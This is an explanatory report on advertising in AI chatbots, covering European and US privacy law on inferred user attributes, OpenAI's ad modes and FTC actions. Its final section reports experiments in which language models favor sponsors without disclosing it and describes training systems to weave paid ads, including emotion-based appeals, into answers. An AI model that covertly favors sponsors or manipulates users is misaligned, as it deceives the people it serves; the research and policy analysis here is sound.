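Clara has a right to a copy of her personal data, normally within a month. After *Nowak*, this should include the label the provider inferred from her chats as well as the chats themselves. If the provider's software infers the label again for every ad and saves nothing, the GDPR still applies to the inference, but there may be nothing to send her. A provider could use this design to reduce what it stores, or to give users less to find.

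Clara's right to correct the label is weaker than it sounds. The Court explained that Nowak couldn't use data-protection law to fix his wrong answers after the exam, because the script was supposed to show what he knew on the day. A provider could similarly argue that "80% likely to be pregnant" accurately records its software's estimate. Clara has a good reply, though. The provider uses the label to predict what she wants to buy, and for that purpose it is wrong if she isn't pregnant.

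If a provider relies on a user's consent to keep a label it has inferred about them, the user can withdraw that consent at any time, and the provider must then delete the label unless it has another legal basis for keeping it. Users can also object to direct marketing without giving a reason, and the provider must then stop using their data for it.

The right to take data to a competitor doesn't help much with inferred attributes. It covers data the user "provided", and European regulators' 2017 guidance excludes conclusions a company draws from that data. Clara can export her question about cheese, but she can't require the provider to export what it inferred from the question. The law therefore only partly removes the difficulty of switching that makes breaking promises profitable in the critics' example.

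### The ban in the Digital Services Act

A second law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), could rule out ads based on the pregnancy even if Clara agreed to them. The DSA regulates online intermediaries and forbids "providers of online platforms" to show ads based on profiling with special category data, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. National data-protection authorities coordinate through the European Data Protection Board, which put out guidelines for consultation on how this ban fits with the GDPR (EDPB, 2025). The board thinks explicit consent doesn't lift the ban, according to Pinsent Masons' *‘Rigid’ guidelines impact online platform advertising*.

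The ban probably doesn't cover ChatGPT. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated the service a "very large online search engine", a class for those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It gave OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The ban mentions only platforms, which the DSA defines as services that store information and disseminate it to the public at a user's request. Instagram does this with a user's photo, but ChatGPT doesn't do it with Clara's questions.

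Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is a hybrid of search engine and platform. According to a figure they cite, it searches the web for 46% of queries. But it also stores what users type and offers custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot that users can set up for a particular task and publish, and these features resemble a platform's. If a court accepted this argument, OpenAI might still reply that a published GPT makes only that part of the service a platform, and that a private chat is still outside the ban. Sandro Gozi, a member of the European Parliament, asked whether existing EU rules can prevent ads targeted with sensitive information from AI chats, as reported in MLex's *OpenAI ads’ use of sensitive information questioned by EU lawmaker Gozi* (2026).

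If the ban doesn't apply, the GDPR still requires explicit consent. OpenAI could then ask Clara for permission to use her health data for ads, while Instagram could not. This seems backward, since people tell a chatbot much more than they tell Instagram.

The designation does give outsiders more information. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI will have to include its ad system in its assessment of risks to society and publish a searchable collection of its ads. The DSA requires such collections to show the main criteria advertisers used to target or exclude groups of people. A researcher could then look for advertisers trying to reach expectant mothers, but would not see the guess about Clara herself.

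According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, 159.1 million people in the EU use ChatGPT's search, more than three times the threshold. But many conversations involve no search, and it isn't settled how far the new duties extend to them. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that Snapchat's designation covered its social network but not its messaging.

### OpenAI's three choices for European users

OpenAI brought ads to 31 European countries in the week of August 24, 2026, after announcing the move in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). The same day, it updated its European privacy policy, which gives a legal basis for each use of personal data. Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, a German analysis, distinguishes three modes for people on the Free and Go plans:

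| Mode | What the ads may depend on | Legal basis | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized ads | Also past chats, ad activity and data from advertisers | Consent | Privacy |
| Generic ads | The current chat, location, time of day and device type | Legitimate interest | Less privacy |
| Free without ads | No ads | Not stated | Some messages and tools |

As far as OpenAI has disclosed, only the generic ads have begun in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) and Switzerland. Its help page still describes personalized ads as "not initially available" there, and there was no public sign of a launch by early December. Notebookcheck, a technology site, pointed out that users had nothing to consent to yet, although some European reports had presented the August launch as a choice about personalization. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from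 whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to ask users for consent before personalized ads begin. The wording of that request will matter because OpenAI can't get explicit consent to something it doesn't explain.

Generic ads are the mode that regulators can judge today. To rely on legitimate interest, a company must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the user's interests don't override it. OpenAI cites its wish to make AI available to everyone and advertisers' wish to reach likely customers. The Court has accepted that a commercial interest can be legitimate, and choosing an ad based on one conversation is far less intrusive than what Facebook did. If Clara asks which mattress to buy, a mattress ad probably wouldn't shock her.

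Her question about nausea is different because legitimate interest isn't among the ten exceptions for health data. OpenAI's rules should keep ads away from that question, but software has to process it to apply the rules, and the software may miss a hint about her health. If she asked for a quiet hotel because she was tired and couldn't drink wine this year, an ad system might treat the chat as one about travel but still use the hint to choose which hotel to advertise. Under the Court's rulings, intention doesn't matter, so OpenAI could be processing health data for ads without an exception that allows it.

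Contextual ads in a chatbot also come close to profiling, which the GDPR defines as using software to evaluate personal aspects such as someone's health, finances or interests. An ad next to a newspaper article depends only on the article, whereas OpenAI's ad model uses several turns of conversation to interpret what a person wants. That evaluates the person even if OpenAI deletes the result immediately.

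OpenAI also relies on legitimate interest for measuring ads and reporting the results to advertisers. That legal basis is easier to defend for counting total views and clicks than for tracking purchases with a pixel. A separate European law generally requires consent before a website can store or read a tracking cookie on someone's device, so a shop in Lyon would need Clara's permission for most uses of the pixel. OpenAI says in its policy that it may use purchase data from advertisers to personalize ads if she consents to personalization. She would then decide separately about the shop's cookie and OpenAI's personalized ads, and she might not connect the two decisions.

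Cornelißen stresses that the policy is OpenAI's own account of its legal position and that no regulator or court has approved it. Hajdari also reported that it was unclear how regulators would treat ads in chatbots (*ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week*, 2026).

### Whether users can really refuse

Consent is valid only if people can refuse without suffering for it. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court said that users who refuse must get an equivalent service without the extra data use, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Meta relied on those words when it introduced a subscription in November 2023. Europeans could either accept personalized ads or pay for Facebook and Instagram without ads, which cost €9.99 a month, or €12.99 through a phone app.

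The European Data Protection Board addressed "consent or pay" models in Opinion 08/2024, issued in April 2024. It concluded that large platforms can't, in most cases, obtain valid consent if users can only choose between accepting personalized ads and paying a fee. It urged platforms to consider adding a free option with ads that use little or no personal data, such as contextual ads. Regulators should also consider whether users who refuse lose something important, such as their contacts on a social network, and whether the company has much more power than they do.

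In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for the same model. It acted under the Digital Markets Act, which requires a few very powerful companies, known as gatekeepers, to offer a less personalized but equivalent service to users who refuse to have their data combined. The fine covered March to November 2024. Meta then introduced a free version with less personalized ads, and in December 2025 the Commission said Meta would give users a clearer choice from January.

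OpenAI's terms look much better than Meta's first version. If Clara refuses personalized ads, she can get generic ones without paying or losing any messages. That is close to the free third option the board recommended. The free mode without ads goes further than the board asked, though it limits what she can do.

This verdict depends on generic ads being lawful without consent. A regulator might decide that they aren't, because ordinary chats contain too much health data for OpenAI to filter out. Someone who wanted to keep her chats out of advertising altogether would then have to pay for a subscription or accept fewer messages and no image generation. OpenAI would be back to consent or pay, with usage limits as an alternative to paying money. The limits might still count as an "appropriate fee", but a regulator would want to know whether they only removed a few messages a day or were tight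 enough to make Clara stop in the middle of a job application.

OpenAI's policy recognizes a right to object to direct marketing and to uses based on legitimate interest. If Clara objects to generic ads, OpenAI can move her to the free mode without ads, which gives her fewer messages. She could argue that this penalizes her for exercising a legal right, and OpenAI could answer that the ads paid for the messages she lost. No European court has yet ruled on this for a chatbot.

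The decision against Meta doesn't bind OpenAI, because ChatGPT isn't a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act. Vermeulen and Lemoine think that designating it as one "no longer looks far-fetched" now that ChatGPT counts as a very large search engine. OpenAI would then need consent before combining personal data from certain separate services, but using old ChatGPT conversations for ChatGPT's own ads might not count as combining.

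### What regulators have done about chatbots

European action against chatbot providers has mostly concerned training, children and transparency rather than advertising. Italy's regulator, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis, failing to inform people properly, failing to report a data breach to the regulator, and lacking age checks. OpenAI appealed, calling the fine disproportionate at nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period. A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 and reportedly annulled it a year later.

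The Garante also fined the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million in 2025, partly because the company hadn't identified a legal basis for processing personal data. The case is relevant because people use Replika to talk about their feelings. The regulator acted even though the company is American and quite small. In early 2025, the Garante ordered a block on DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, after its makers gave unsatisfactory answers about how they handled Italians' data.

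Ireland's regulator would normally lead a case about OpenAI's European ads, because OpenAI's Dublin company is responsible for users' data in the European Economic Area. Other national authorities can object to the regulator's draft decision, and the European Data Protection Board settles disputes. In Meta's case, more than four and a half years passed between the complaint and the fine, and a provider could earn a lot from unlawful profiles in that time.

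The maximum fine under the GDPR is 4% of a company's worldwide revenue in the previous year, or €20 million if that is higher. OpenAI's revenue is running at about $50 billion a year, so after a full year at that rate the maximum would be about $2 billion, or $12.60 for each of the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search. In the earlier worked example, a profile that raised ad revenue by 24% earned 49 cents per user per year before legal risk. Such profiles would lose money on average if the chance of a maximum fine were above about 4% a year. But regulators rarely come close to the maximum, and if the fine were a tenth of it, the chance would have to be above about 39%.

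Regulators can forbid a use of data and require a company to delete what it obtained unlawfully. Such an order can cost a company more than a fine because it would reduce the value of its profiles in every later year. The risk of an order may therefore be a stronger reason than the risk of a fine for OpenAI to introduce ads in Europe without personalization.

### The proposal to amend the Regulation

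In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The changes have not become law and would need approval from both the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

Under one proposed change, whether information counts as personal data would depend more on who holds it. Information wouldn't be personal data for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. This could free a firm that receives chats without names from some duties, but not OpenAI when it chooses ads for Clara's account. The data protection board and the EU's data protection supervisor opposed this part of the proposal in early 2026, arguing that it would narrow the definition of personal data too much.

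The proposal would also confirm that companies may develop and operate AI systems on the basis of legitimate interest, subject to the usual balancing of interests and an unconditional right to object. It would add an exception for special category data that remain in an AI system despite efforts to keep them out. This exception is for leftover data, so it fits poorly with a label that a provider creates and uses on purpose, even if the provider argues that a language model choosing ads is an AI system in operation.

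A leaked draft of the proposal had gone much further. It would have limited most of the stricter protection to data that directly reveal something sensitive, reversing much of *OT*. The inference that Clara was probably pregnant would then have been ordinary personal data, since she never said she was. The Commission dropped that change before publishing the proposal.

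## What the law permits in the United States and elsewhere

In Europe, a provider needs a legal basis before it can use a chat to choose ads. In the United States, it may generally do so unless a particular law forbids it. Congress has never passed a general privacy law, only laws for certain kinds of company or data. The main health privacy law, HIPAA, applies mostly to doctors, hospitals and insurers, so it protects what Ana tells a dermatologist about her rash but not what she types into her personal ChatGPT account. For most other data, a provider has to disclose its practices and follow them. About twenty states add rights, mostly to see data and to opt out of some uses. OpenAI can therefore leave personalized ads on until Ana turns them off, while in Lyon it would first need Clara's consent.

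### Seeing a guess in California

Suppose Ana lives in Sacramento before she moves to Denver. The California Consumer Privacy Act, in force since 2020, counts an inference as personal information if a business uses it "to create a profile about a consumer" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Attorney General Issues Opinion Interpreting "Inferences" Under CCPA*, 2022). Most of the guesses in Ana's profile would qualify.

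*Opinion No. 20-303*, from the California attorney general's office, concludes that people's right to know what a business holds about them covers guesses the business made itself (Bonta and Lee, 2022). According to WilmerHale (2022), the guess must come from personal information and the business must use it to build a profile. Trade secrets are exempt, so a user could ask to see the guess "probably has eczema" but not the method that produced it. Courts usually take such opinions seriously but don't have to follow them.

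Ana may be able to see a guess about her but not have it deleted. The act's right to deletion covers information that a business collected from the consumer, and a provider can argue that it produced the guess itself. The profile condition also leaves a gap, because if an ad system infers from the current chat that Ana is short of money, picks an ad and then deletes the conclusion, it has arguably not created a profile.

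### Why opting out leaves a provider's own ads alone

Californians can tell a business not to sell or share their information. Selling means giving it to another company for money or something else of value. Sharing means giving it to another company for ads based on what people do across different businesses' websites. OpenAI can use Ana's chats to choose an ad without selling or sharing them, because it doesn't have to give them to another company.

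| What happens to Ana's data | Can she stop it by opting out of sale and sharing? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI uses her old chats to choose an ad in ChatGPT | No, because OpenAI doesn't pass them on |
| A furniture shop sends OpenAI her purchases to target later ads | Probably, but she has to tell the shop |
| OpenAI gives her details to another company to target ads there | Yes, by telling OpenAI |
| A provider sells her chats to a data broker | Yes, by telling the provider |

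The third row describes a realistic case. PPC Land reported that OpenAI disclosed for the first time, in its US privacy policy of April 30, 2026, that it shares user information with marketing partners for targeting by third parties. OpenAI also lets users turn off the use in the first row, though these opt-outs don't require it to.

The rule favors companies that own both the ad space and the profile. A newspaper that relies on outside ad networks loses much of its targeting when a reader opts out, while Google, Meta and OpenAI can keep targeting ads based on what people do in their own products. California's privacy regulator proposed draft rules in 2024 that would have let people opt out of profiling for a company's own ads, but it dropped that part in 2025 after businesses objected.

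The act also lets people limit how businesses use their sensitive information, such as health data. A business doesn't have to offer this limit if it doesn't use the information to infer characteristics about people, which probably explains why OpenAI added a sentence to its policy in May saying that it doesn't process sensitive data for that purpose.

Ana gets stronger protection for health data when she moves to Colorado. The state requires consent for processing sensitive data, and its rules extend this to sensitive conclusions that a company draws from ordinary data. A company can skip consent only under strict conditions, including deleting the conclusion within 24 hours. A provider would need Ana's permission to keep "probably has eczema" in her advertising profile, but not "likely to need credit soon", because Colorado doesn't treat financial trouble as sensitive. Washington State's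 My Health My Data Act also covers health information that a company infers from other data, and lets people sue over violations.

### When changing a promise is illegal

The FTC can act against any company whose practices are deceptive or unfair. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

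BetterHelp, an online therapy service, promised to keep its users' health information private. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp gave Facebook and other companies users' email addresses and answers to health questions for advertising, and in 2023 the company agreed to pay $7.8 million. OpenAI would face a similar case if it gave advertisers people's chats after promising not to. A provider that had never made that promise would be harder to pursue, so the law gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible.

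The FTC's position on previously collected data goes back to a 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which sold the reading course Hooked on Phonics. The company had promised not to pass on its customers' information, but it rented the information to marketers anyway and then rewrote its policy to allow this. The FTC called it unfair to apply the new policy to data collected under the old one, and the company gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. Since then, the FTC has held that a company needs people's express agreement before significantly changing how it uses data it already has. In February 2024, FTC staff warned AI companies against quietly rewriting their terms.

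This doctrine bears on the archive that worries Hitzig. OpenAI used to say that it didn't use chats to build individual advertising profiles. If it now uses Ana's 2024 chats to choose ads because she never found the switch, the FTC could argue that she never expressly agreed. OpenAI could answer that it had described its practice at the time without promising to keep it, and that it announced the change. The FTC has not publicly tested this question.

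The doctrine may also explain why Google asked existing users for permission before linking DoubleClick's data to their names in 2016 but turned the feature on by default for new accounts. Anthropic similarly applied its 2025 terms only to new and resumed chats.

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair act, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its quickest way of recovering money for consumers. In the earlier two-year example, users could believe a provider's promise if breaking it would cost the provider more than $500, but the FTC might not be able to impose a penalty that large. A company that breaks an existing FTC order faces much larger penalties. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 order.

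The FTC can also make a company delete what it built with misused data. In 2021 Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, settled charges that it had misled users about facial recognition and about deleting their photos. The settlement required it to delete the models it had trained on those photos. The FTC might hesitate to seek such an order against one of OpenAI's main models, which are very expensive to train. A smaller model that predicts which ads people will click would be a more plausible target.

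### The inquiry into companion chatbots

On September 11, 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they handle chatbots that act as companions, especially for children and teenagers. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) lists them as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Among other things, the FTC asked how they use or share personal information from conversations and, as Loeb & Loeb noted, how they make money from engagement.

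The FTC could learn things from the answers that outsiders can only guess at, such as how much longer people stay when a chatbot flatters them. But it requested them under its power to study an industry, which it can use without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. There was no public sign of a report by early December 2026.

In a separate investigation that began in 2026, the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over harm to consumers, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October. The investigation concerns recent safety incidents, and no public information links it to advertising.

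### Wiretap suits over chats

American users have also turned to laws against eavesdropping. On May 13, 2026, Amargo Couture, a Californian, sued OpenAI on behalf of American ChatGPT users. She alleges that tracking code on ChatGPT's website sent the topics of people's conversations, their email addresses and persistent identifiers to Meta and Google, according to PPC Land. Saje Lim made similar claims in a second suit, according to Top Class Actions (2026). A plaintiff brought a comparable case against Perplexity earlier in the year but dropped it, Futurism reported.

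These suits are threatening because California's wiretap law allows damages of $5,000 per violation, even if no one lost money. A class of 100,000 people with one violation each could claim $500 million.

Courts have been fairly receptive to such claims so far. In August 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss a case against ConverseNow, whose software had answered a customer's call to Domino's, according to Wilson Sonsini. The ruling means only that the customer could win if her account is true. *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) describes a string of early rulings that mostly favored plaintiffs, and reports two new suits. In one, a woman is suing Granola, a note-taking app she never used, which she says recorded her in somebody else's meeting. Federal claims may be harder to win because the federal Wiretap Act has an exception for the ordinary course of business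 (Holland & Knight, 2026).

Wiretap laws deal mainly with outsiders who listen in. When a user writes to ChatGPT, OpenAI is the other party to the conversation, so these laws are poorly suited to challenging its own ads. If plaintiffs won many wiretap cases, providers might even respond by removing outside trackers and doing more of the targeting themselves.

### State and federal bills in 2026

By November, the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) had counted about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Many deal with self-harm, children or telling people they are talking to a machine, and only some restrict advertising. Companies have helped write some of the bills, and NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) describes efforts to word them so key products are exempt.

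Utah has one of the strictest rules. Under Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), in force since May 2025, the supplier of a mental health chatbot may not use what a user types to decide whether to show an ad, what to advertise or how to present it, even if the user consents. This rules out contextual ads as well as personalized ones. The only exception is for ads for the chatbot itself. Violations can cost up to $2,500 each.

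The law covers a chatbot if its conversations resemble those with a therapist and a reasonable person would believe it can help treat or manage a mental health condition. Many people use ChatGPT that way, but OpenAI would presumably argue that a general assistant isn't a mental health chatbot.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) on August 5, but it has not become law. The text that Senator Ed Markey offered the committee defines personal data to include inferences. If a company knew, or should have known from the circumstances, that a user was under 18, the text would bar it from showing them ads, profiling them or training models on their chats. The text defines profiling as classifying "personality and behavioral characteristics", which might not cover a guess that a user has eczema. But another clause would allow a company to use what a minor types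 only to produce replies and to find and reduce risks of harm, so the company couldn't base an ad on the guess.

The bill would also end most chatbot memory for teenagers. A session would expire after 12 hours without a message, or after three days at most, and later replies couldn't draw on it. Parents could extend the limit to no more than 30 days. Broadband Breakfast reports that senators argued over how long chatbots should be allowed to keep data. EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) reports that the committee removed people's right to sue.

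The federal proposals would give adults less protection. Representative Seth Magaziner introduced the *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026) in August. It would require a label whenever a commercial arrangement influences an answer, and let people sue for their losses or up to $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. It wouldn't stop a provider from using a profile to choose an ad shown below an independent answer. Another proposal would ban the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems, as Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data*. That ban would probably have little effect on a company that keeps the data and sells ad space.

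Laws that protect children can also lead a provider to infer more about its users. California's Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and had OpenAI's support (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The law requires operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Many will presumably prefer to determine ages, which OpenAI already does partly from people's chats.

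### A duty of loyalty

Most of these laws regulate particular uses of data. In 2016 Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed a broader duty, arguing that the law should treat companies such as Google and Facebook as "information fiduciaries". A fiduciary, such as a doctor or lawyer, must act in a client's interest. People give online companies sensitive information because they depend on them, and they can't check what the companies do with it. Balkin thought these companies should therefore have duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though narrower ones than a doctor's.

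He also had a constitutional reason. American courts can treat limits on the use of data as limits on free speech, but they have long accepted that a lawyer may not reveal a client's secrets. If the law recognized a similar relationship between users and online companies, privacy rules would be easier to defend.

Balkin thought a company could advertise to its users and still be loyal to them. It could show Ana an ad for a moving company, but it would betray her if it used its guess that she was short of money to steer her toward a ruinous loan. The idea suits chatbots better than it suited Facebook because people ask chatbots for advice.

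Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen of Columbia University criticized the proposal to make companies like Facebook owe their users a duty of loyalty in 2019. The directors of an American company already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders. Facebook earns more when its users spend more time on the site and reveal more about themselves, so its directors would have to serve two groups whose interests conflict every day. A doctor may be tempted to order an unnecessary test, but medicine as a whole doesn't depend on doctors doing so. Khan and Pozen thought that a weak duty would stop only the worst abuses, while a strong one would be incompatible with Facebook's business. They preferred to address that business and the company's market power directly.

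Balkin replied that directors have to pursue profit within the law, so a statute protecting users would take priority over shareholders' wishes, just as a factory's owners can't demand that it pollute a river illegally. This seems legally right, but the incentive that Khan and Pozen describe would remain. Managers would tend to choose the cheapest reading of "loyalty", and Ana would struggle to prove that a particular ad was disloyal. Utah's rule is much cruder, but it is easier to tell when somebody has broken it.

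OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which softens the conflict. But both are incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders can sue to make directors consider anyone else's interests. A group of senators proposed duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality in the Data Care Act of 2018, but Congress never passed it.

### Britain, South Korea and Brazil

Meta held back its chat-based ads in the European Union, Britain and South Korea, but not in Brazil, although its privacy law also resembles the GDPR.

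Britain kept most of the GDPR's text after leaving the EU but has applied it more flexibly. In March 2025 Meta settled a case with Tanya O'Carroll, a campaigner, by agreeing to stop using her personal data to target ads at her. The Information Commissioner's Office had supported her view that targeted ads are direct marketing, which people have an absolute right to refuse. Meta then offered British users a choice between personalized ads and a subscription starting at £2.99 a month. The Office welcomed this, although EU regulators had concluded that large platforms usually can't get valid consent that way.

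In 2022, South Korea's regulator fined Google and Meta about 100 billion won in total (roughly $70 million) for using people's activity on other websites and apps for ads without proper consent. In 2024 it fined Meta another 21.6 billion won, partly for inferring users' religion, politics and sexuality from the pages they liked and the ads they clicked, and letting about 4,000 advertisers target them on that basis. These fines may help explain why Meta held back its chat-based ads in South Korea.

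Under Brazilian law, data used to build a behavioral profile of an identified person can be personal data. In July 2024 Brazil's regulator ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, with a fine of 50,000 reais for each day of delay. It lifted the ban at the end of August, after Meta agreed to inform users better and make opting out easier. For adults, this opt-out approach is closer to American practice than to the consent that Europe requires for personalized ads. Brazil is stricter about minors, and a law in force since March 2026 forbids companies to profile them for advertising.

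## Whether paid placement changes what assistants say

Privacy laws mostly limit which data a provider can use to choose an ad. They do much less to regulate whether the ad may influence the answer. OpenAI promises that its ads never do. In experiments, many language models favor a sponsor when their instructions nudge them to, and they often don't mention the sponsorship. So far, the outside data on ChatGPT are consistent with OpenAI's promise but too limited to confirm it.

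### When the user's best option loses

Suppose Ana asks which mattress to buy, and the assistant recommends the one with the highest score:

score = benefit to Ana + w × revenue for the provider

The benefit is what the mattress is worth to Ana minus its price. The weight w is how much a dollar for the provider counts compared with a dollar for Ana. Here are three invented mattresses and their scores at four different weights:

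| Mattress | Benefit to Ana | Revenue for the provider | w = 0 | w = 0.4 | w = 0.8 | w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $100 | $0 | **100** | **100** | 100 | 100 |
| Mid-range, sponsored | $90 | $20 | 90 | 98 | **106** | 120 |
| Luxury, sponsored | $50 | $60 | 50 | 74 | 98 | **140** |

The assistant switches to the mid-range mattress when w passes 0.5, which leaves Ana $10 worse off, and to the luxury one when w passes 1, which leaves her $50 worse off. She is certain to get her best option only if w is zero or if that option also earns the provider the most.

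A small weight can be harmless, as 0.4 is in this example, because the sponsored mattresses earn too little to make up for being worse. But an assistant also decides which product to mention first and how warmly to describe it, and some of those choices are so close that even a tiny weight would change them.

Managers who choose between versions of a model partly by ad revenue, as in the earlier example of the version that earned 3% more, give revenue some weight even if no engineer sets a value for w. OpenAI's design is meant to keep w at zero by choosing the answer and the ad separately, so that revenue affects only the choice of ad.

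### How a model can learn to write ads into its answers

Other companies' researchers are working on ads inside the answer. Such an ad can come with reasons that fit the user's question, and it is harder to skip than one in a box underneath. It may also be harder to recognize. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of people's preferences, has judges compare versions of an answer and choose separately which one reads more smoothly and which ad is easier to notice. An answer could easily read more smoothly because its ad is harder to notice.

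Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), who work for Taobao and Tmall, the shopping businesses of the Chinese company Alibaba, describe one such system in *LLM-Auction*. The model receives the user's question, the user's profile, and all the candidate ads with their bids, and writes a single answer that includes some of the ads. The bids change how likely the model is to write one answer instead of another, whereas advertisers in an ordinary ad auction bid for a space.

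The system's objective starts with advertising value, which is the sum of each ad's bid multiplied by the chance that the user clicks on it. It then subtracts a penalty for breaking rules about how to insert ads, and another for writing very differently from the original model.

Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the current language model answers questions, and a separate model learns from users' clicks to predict which ads people will click, given the full text of the answer. In the second, the language model writes five answers to each question, and the click predictor helps score them. Training then makes the language model more likely to write answers like the best one and less likely to write answers like those that scored much lower. The steps have to alternate because the predictor learned from the old answers and may misjudge the new ones.

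Anthropic's argument against ads uses the example of a user who has trouble sleeping. Suppose a mattress company bids 80 cents per click for that user. If one draft suggests less coffee and mentions the mattress at the end, where 10% of users click on it, the draft earns an average of 8 cents. If another opens with the mattress and 40% click, it earns 32 cents. A system that chooses drafts by expected ad revenue would pick the second, even if the first is better advice.

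The penalty for departing from the original model limits this effect. In theory, the ideal model under this objective multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(reward/β), where a larger β means a stricter penalty. If the original model writes the coffee draft 90% of the time and the mattress draft 10%, a β of 20 raises the mattress draft to about 27%, and a β of 10 raises it to 55%. Lowering β therefore has much the same effect as raising w.

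Zhao and colleagues tested the system on 3,000 invented people, played by a language model that asked five questions as each person and decided which of 100 real shopping ads to click. The trained model earned 60% more per question than the best earlier method they tried, while showing 2.4 ads per answer instead of 3.3. The click rate rose from 55% to 76%. Real people would surely click less often, and Zhao and colleagues describe the simulation as a sandbox, not a substitute for real feedback.

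In another test, revenue fell by 55% when the click predictor was not given the answer's text. Much of the revenue evidently depends on how the answer presents the ad, so a provider has a strong reason to let advertising shape the wording.

The experiment did not reward the model for good advice. The rule penalty covered only excessive ads and formatting errors, though Zhao and colleagues say developers could add measures of trust or bias. The researchers did keep the ads' titles unchanged and mark them in the text.

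This kind of advertising creates a new use for inferred attributes because the model also receives the user's profile. In ChatGPT's current design, the guess that Ana is short of money might affect which ad appears below her answer, while in a system like this one, it could affect the sentence that recommends the mattress.

*LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) proposes a more direct method, which finds the parts of a model's network that make it more likely to recommend particular brands and adjusts them according to the auction. The method's objective also counts the user's benefit, so promoting a brand so strongly that the answer gets worse becomes more expensive.

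### Proposed safeguards

A provider can keep ads from changing an answer by finishing the answer before choosing any ads. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that writes an ordinary answer, then places marked ads between its sentences without changing their wording or order. Advertisers submit their ads in advance, so the provider can check them for false claims, and no model rewrites the ads.

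Advertisers bid on broad subjects, which Xu and colleagues call genres, and never see the user's question. Suppose an airline bids $2 for readers interested in flights. The system estimates an 80% chance that someone reading the transport paragraph of Ana's moving plan is thinking about flights, and a 10% chance for someone reading about apartments. The first position is worth $1.60 to the airline and the second 20 cents, so its ad is more likely to appear after the transport paragraph. Keeping Ana's question private makes the targeting less precise, because the system can't determine whether she wants a cheap seat or business class.

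Like ChatGPT's separate ad system, this keeps advertising from changing a finished answer, but not from affecting how the model is trained. If the provider preferred models whose answers had more good places for ads, advertising would still influence the answers.

Another proposal is to grade the user's interest and the advertiser's separately. In *NaiAD*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 58,999 answers containing ads. They scored each answer's value to the user by its relevance and coherence, and its value to the advertiser by the ad's effectiveness and the user's likely wish to click. They included answers that were good for one side and poor for the other, because language models tend to write answers that are good or bad on every measure. They corrected the automated scores using human ratings of 684 answers.

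Separate scores let a developer see when an ad benefits the advertiser at the user's expense. But relevance and coherence measure only whether the answer addresses the question and reads well, so a fluent recommendation of the luxury mattress could score highly on both and still cost Ana $50.

Zhang and colleagues also found four ways models connect a question to an ad. Some link the two through shared values, a lifestyle or a similar kind of craftsmanship. In the fourth, the model identifies the emotion behind the question and offers the product as relief. A developer could use the collection to train a model in this technique, which is close to the manipulation Hitzig warned about.

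### Text that only the ad system reads

Even when ads stay below the answer, advertisers can try to influence where their ads rank with text that users never see, such as ChatGPT's context hints. *CHO-BENCH* (Zhang, Fei and Xiao, 2026) tested how much these hints help. It ranked the same ads for the same questions with and without hints for one of the ads, in more than 1.19 million comparisons.

Hints moved an ad up by 0.56 to 1.16 places on average, depending on the data and the type of hint, and raised its chance of coming first by 5 to 14 percentage points. Adding more hints moved the ad up further, though each extra hint had a smaller effect. In one setup, an ad rose 1.3 places with three hints, 2.4 with twenty, and 3.2 with a hundred.

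One example is a real ad for HelloFresh meal kits that ChatGPT showed to someone asking how to build muscle. The question doesn't mention food, but a hint about people who want to gain muscle can connect it to meal kits. The ad may be useful to the reader or just good salesmanship, and the rankings alone can't distinguish the two.

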